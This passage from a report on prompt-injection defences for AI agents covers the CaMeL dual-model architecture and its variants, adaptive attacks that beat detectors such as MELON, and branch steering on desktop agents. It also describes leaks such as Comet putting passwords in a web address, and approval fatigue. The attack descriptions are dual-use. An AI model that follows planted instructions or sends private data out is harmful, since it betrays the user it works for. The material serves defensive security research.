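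Fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke all of a selected set of scenarios and defences, while an automated search broke 69 per cent of them.

These rates don't measure how much effort a criminal would need. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors could use the detector's confidence score. Their attacks on MELON succeeded 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of its design and 76 per cent without it. The rates also come from different tests, so they aren't a reliable basis for ranking the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of what Google found on public web pages. However,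 combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks.

Fixed tests continue to make these defences look strong. He and colleagues reported in November 2026 that fixed AgentDojo attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded on average 3.33 per cent of the time against PIGuard and 3.86 per cent against MELON. Nasr and colleagues had beaten both defences a year earlier. Newer models resist adaptive attacks better than older ones, but Xiong and colleagues' attacks sometimes succeeded even against Claude Opus 4.8.

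### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL is designed on the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool a model, so the model that reads such text cannot act. Willison (2023) proposed the basic idea in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*. One model takes the user's request and controls the tools, and another reads untrusted text and has no tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed the idea into CaMeL in 2025.

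Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses an example from their paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles such a request as follows:

1. The planner, a model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it.
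2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program and fetches the notes.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the reader, a model with no tools. The reader has to return each answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with the people who may read it. Bob's address comes from the notes, so it inherits their label.
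5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the email goes out. Otherwise, the user can be the one to decide.

If an attacker edits the notes to add an instruction to forward the whole inbox, it has no effect, because the planner never receives it and the reader can't send email. But if the attacker replaces Bob's address with their own, the reader returns the false address. Willison's original design would then send the document to the attacker, while CaMeL checks the address and can block the email or ask the user.

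The attacker could also replace the document's name with a payroll file's. A policy can block this if Bob isn't allowed to read the payroll file. If he is, CaMeL might send him the wrong document.

### What CaMeL guarantees

As long as CaMeL's interpreter works correctly, untrusted text can't add steps to the planner's program. Its data protection is only as good as its policies, which someone has to write and maintain. CaMeL also can't guarantee that the reader model's answers are true, so a planted sentence could still put false information in a summary.

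CaMeL doesn't defend against jailbreaks, because its planner trusts the user's request. In AgentForger, the attacker's instruction arrived in the place reserved for the user's, so the planner would have trusted it and written a program to carry it out. Policies might still have blocked some of the later actions.

Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design at all. If a user says "do what Daniel's email asks", the planner can't write the steps without reading the email, but letting it read the email would remove the separation that makes CaMeL safe.

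When tasks suit CaMeL, it can reduce task completion only moderately. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.29 to 1.71 per cent, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 61.86 to 57.73 per cent. He and colleagues don't explain how the remaining attacks succeeded. Those attacks may have changed data in ways CaMeL's policies allowed.

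CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, which makes some rules hard to enforce. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a company that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would notice the missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it starts, using rules such as:

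AG( send money → ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted) )

AG means "at every point on every possible path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted text. If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the problem to the planner, which can then rewrite the program. To keep the check manageable, CaMeLoT assumes a loop could stop after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

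### Plans for a screen

An email tool has a clear purpose, and a policy can check the recipient, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Clicking the same point could close a window or delete a file, so a computer-use agent normally looks at the screen before each action. This can expose its planner to text an attacker has planted there.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program in advance with steps for different possible screens. For example, the program can query the reader about whether a cookie banner is visible and follow different steps depending on the answer. The reader supplies answers and screen coordinates but can't add steps. The programs average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half the steps go unused in any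 one run.

The paper reports that this design keeps up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks. The figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently complete without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 (28.4 per cent) on the first. Five attempts are much less useful in practice unless the software can identify which one worked, and a failed attempt may already have changed the user's files.

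Foerster and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 19 per cent for small open models. With UI-TARS as the reader, the protected agent scored 29.0 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for UI-TARS alone. But the protected agent was allowed three attempts, and its score includes 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. On the 339 tasks that OSWorld can check automatically, the protected agent's first-attempt success rate was 15.0 per cent.

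A better planner would probably help more than a better reader. Agents with three very different readers completed between 65 and 68 per cent of 60 tasks within five attempts. Of nine planners compared on 17 tasks, the best completed 12. The design uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, a modest increase for a guarantee that content on the screen can't add steps to the plan.

Even with that guarantee, an attacker can influence which of the prepared steps the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner can get the agent to click it and open the attacker's website. The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies because clicks are hard to judge with a policy. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the reader's answer, but some attacks got past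 both. Stricter checks also flagged legitimate pages.

The attacker's website still can't make the agent run a program unless the plan already includes a suitable step. Rehberger's web page would probably have failed to install his remote-control software if the user had only asked the agent to open the page. The protection is weaker when the user asks the agent to install software by following a forum thread, as in RedTeamCUA. The planner can't determine the right commands in advance, and if they come from the thread, an attacker who can post there may be able to change them.

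### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf. Engineers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that they can't remove it from a language model, so they should limit what a tricked model can do.

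A sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but an attacker can still take whatever is inside it, as Rehberger warned users of OpenHands. Network limits can stop stolen data from leaving, but most agents need some outside connections. Rehberger bypassed the preset list of permitted sites in OpenAI's Codex, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can leak data in a plausible message.

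Narrow permissions can fail in a similar way, by blocking the direct route to a result but leaving another one open. Cline's restrictions on its agent didn't cover the shared cache, and OpenAI's block on purchases in Atlas didn't cover Amazon's own assistant.

In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

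Mint gives an example of a task that needs all three. A user asks an agent to summarise a thousand-page external document, compare it with private files and email the result to the team. The developer could withhold the private files, accept only documents from trusted people, or have the agent draft the email for a person to send. Each choice makes the agent safer but leaves the user with more work. A restricted mode involves the same trade-off. Atlas's logged-out mode, for example, can be used to research a product but not to check an order.

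The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because an agent can send data out without using email. Comet, for example, leaked passwords by putting them in a web address and opening it. The rule also protects only against theft, so an agent that can't communicate with anyone can still delete the user's files.

Chu argues in a survey that a defence in one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to a different layer. A filter on incoming email, for instance, won't find an instruction that is already in the agent's memory. Chu sorted 116 papers by the layer they concern and by how quickly an attack takes effect. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, including three for which researchers had documented attacks. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts are uncertain.

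David C also recommends keeping detailed logs, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool call. Failed tool calls can be an early warning, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. Investigators could also use logs this detailed to find the text that caused a hijack, but the logs would contain a lot of private data that needs protection.

### When users stop reading requests for approval

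Asking the user to confirm an action helps only if the user pays attention. In Liao and colleagues' tests of Operator, attacks succeeded about four times as often when the user approved everything as when the user rejected the attack. Real users will often do something in between.

AI Now warned that people who see many approval requests stop reading them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. The CaMeL paper lists it among the system's limitations. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when he was tired from jet lag. This is only one case and didn't involve an agent, but it shows that expertise doesn't reliably protect people.

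Asking users for confirmation less often should help. CaMeL can send an email to a trusted address without confirmation and ask only when the recipient is unfamiliar. A request that names the recipient and attachments also gives the user something specific to check, unlike a general question about whether to continue.

Ordinary software should decide when to ask the user for approval and what to show them, because a hijacked agent can get both wrong, as Zenity's attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome showed.

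### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Both OpenAI and David C, whose post sets out the UK National Cyber Security Centre's position, doubt that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. David C distrusts products that claim to stop it, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

David C also warns that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL databases but few had adequate protection. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to many products in the same way.

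Supporters of secure architecture are more hopeful. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that CaMeL "seems like an important advance". Willison called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. He considers a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) also praised a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. They propose deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks, in exchange for much better protection.

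These positions are closer than they seem, because David C is talking about the model and CaMeL's guarantee concerns the software around it. He recommends both CaMeL and the design patterns paper. CaMeL's developers say they haven't fully solved prompt injection. Five of them also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so they combine confidence in architecture with strong doubts about training and detectors.

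The main disagreement is over how much useful work an agent can do within such limits. An agent that files invoices can follow a fixed program and doesn't need to send email, so its developer can rule out most of the attacks in this report. Foerster and colleagues argue that many desktop tasks also depend less on what appears on the screen than people assume. They expect better planners to complete more of these tasks, but their own first-attempt results leave much room for improvement.

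A general assistant is much harder to defend. Someone who asks it to handle their inbox wants it to act on some requests from other people and ignore the rest. CaMeL can stop it from sending a document to the wrong address, but the user or a policy written in advance still has to determine which requests it should follow.
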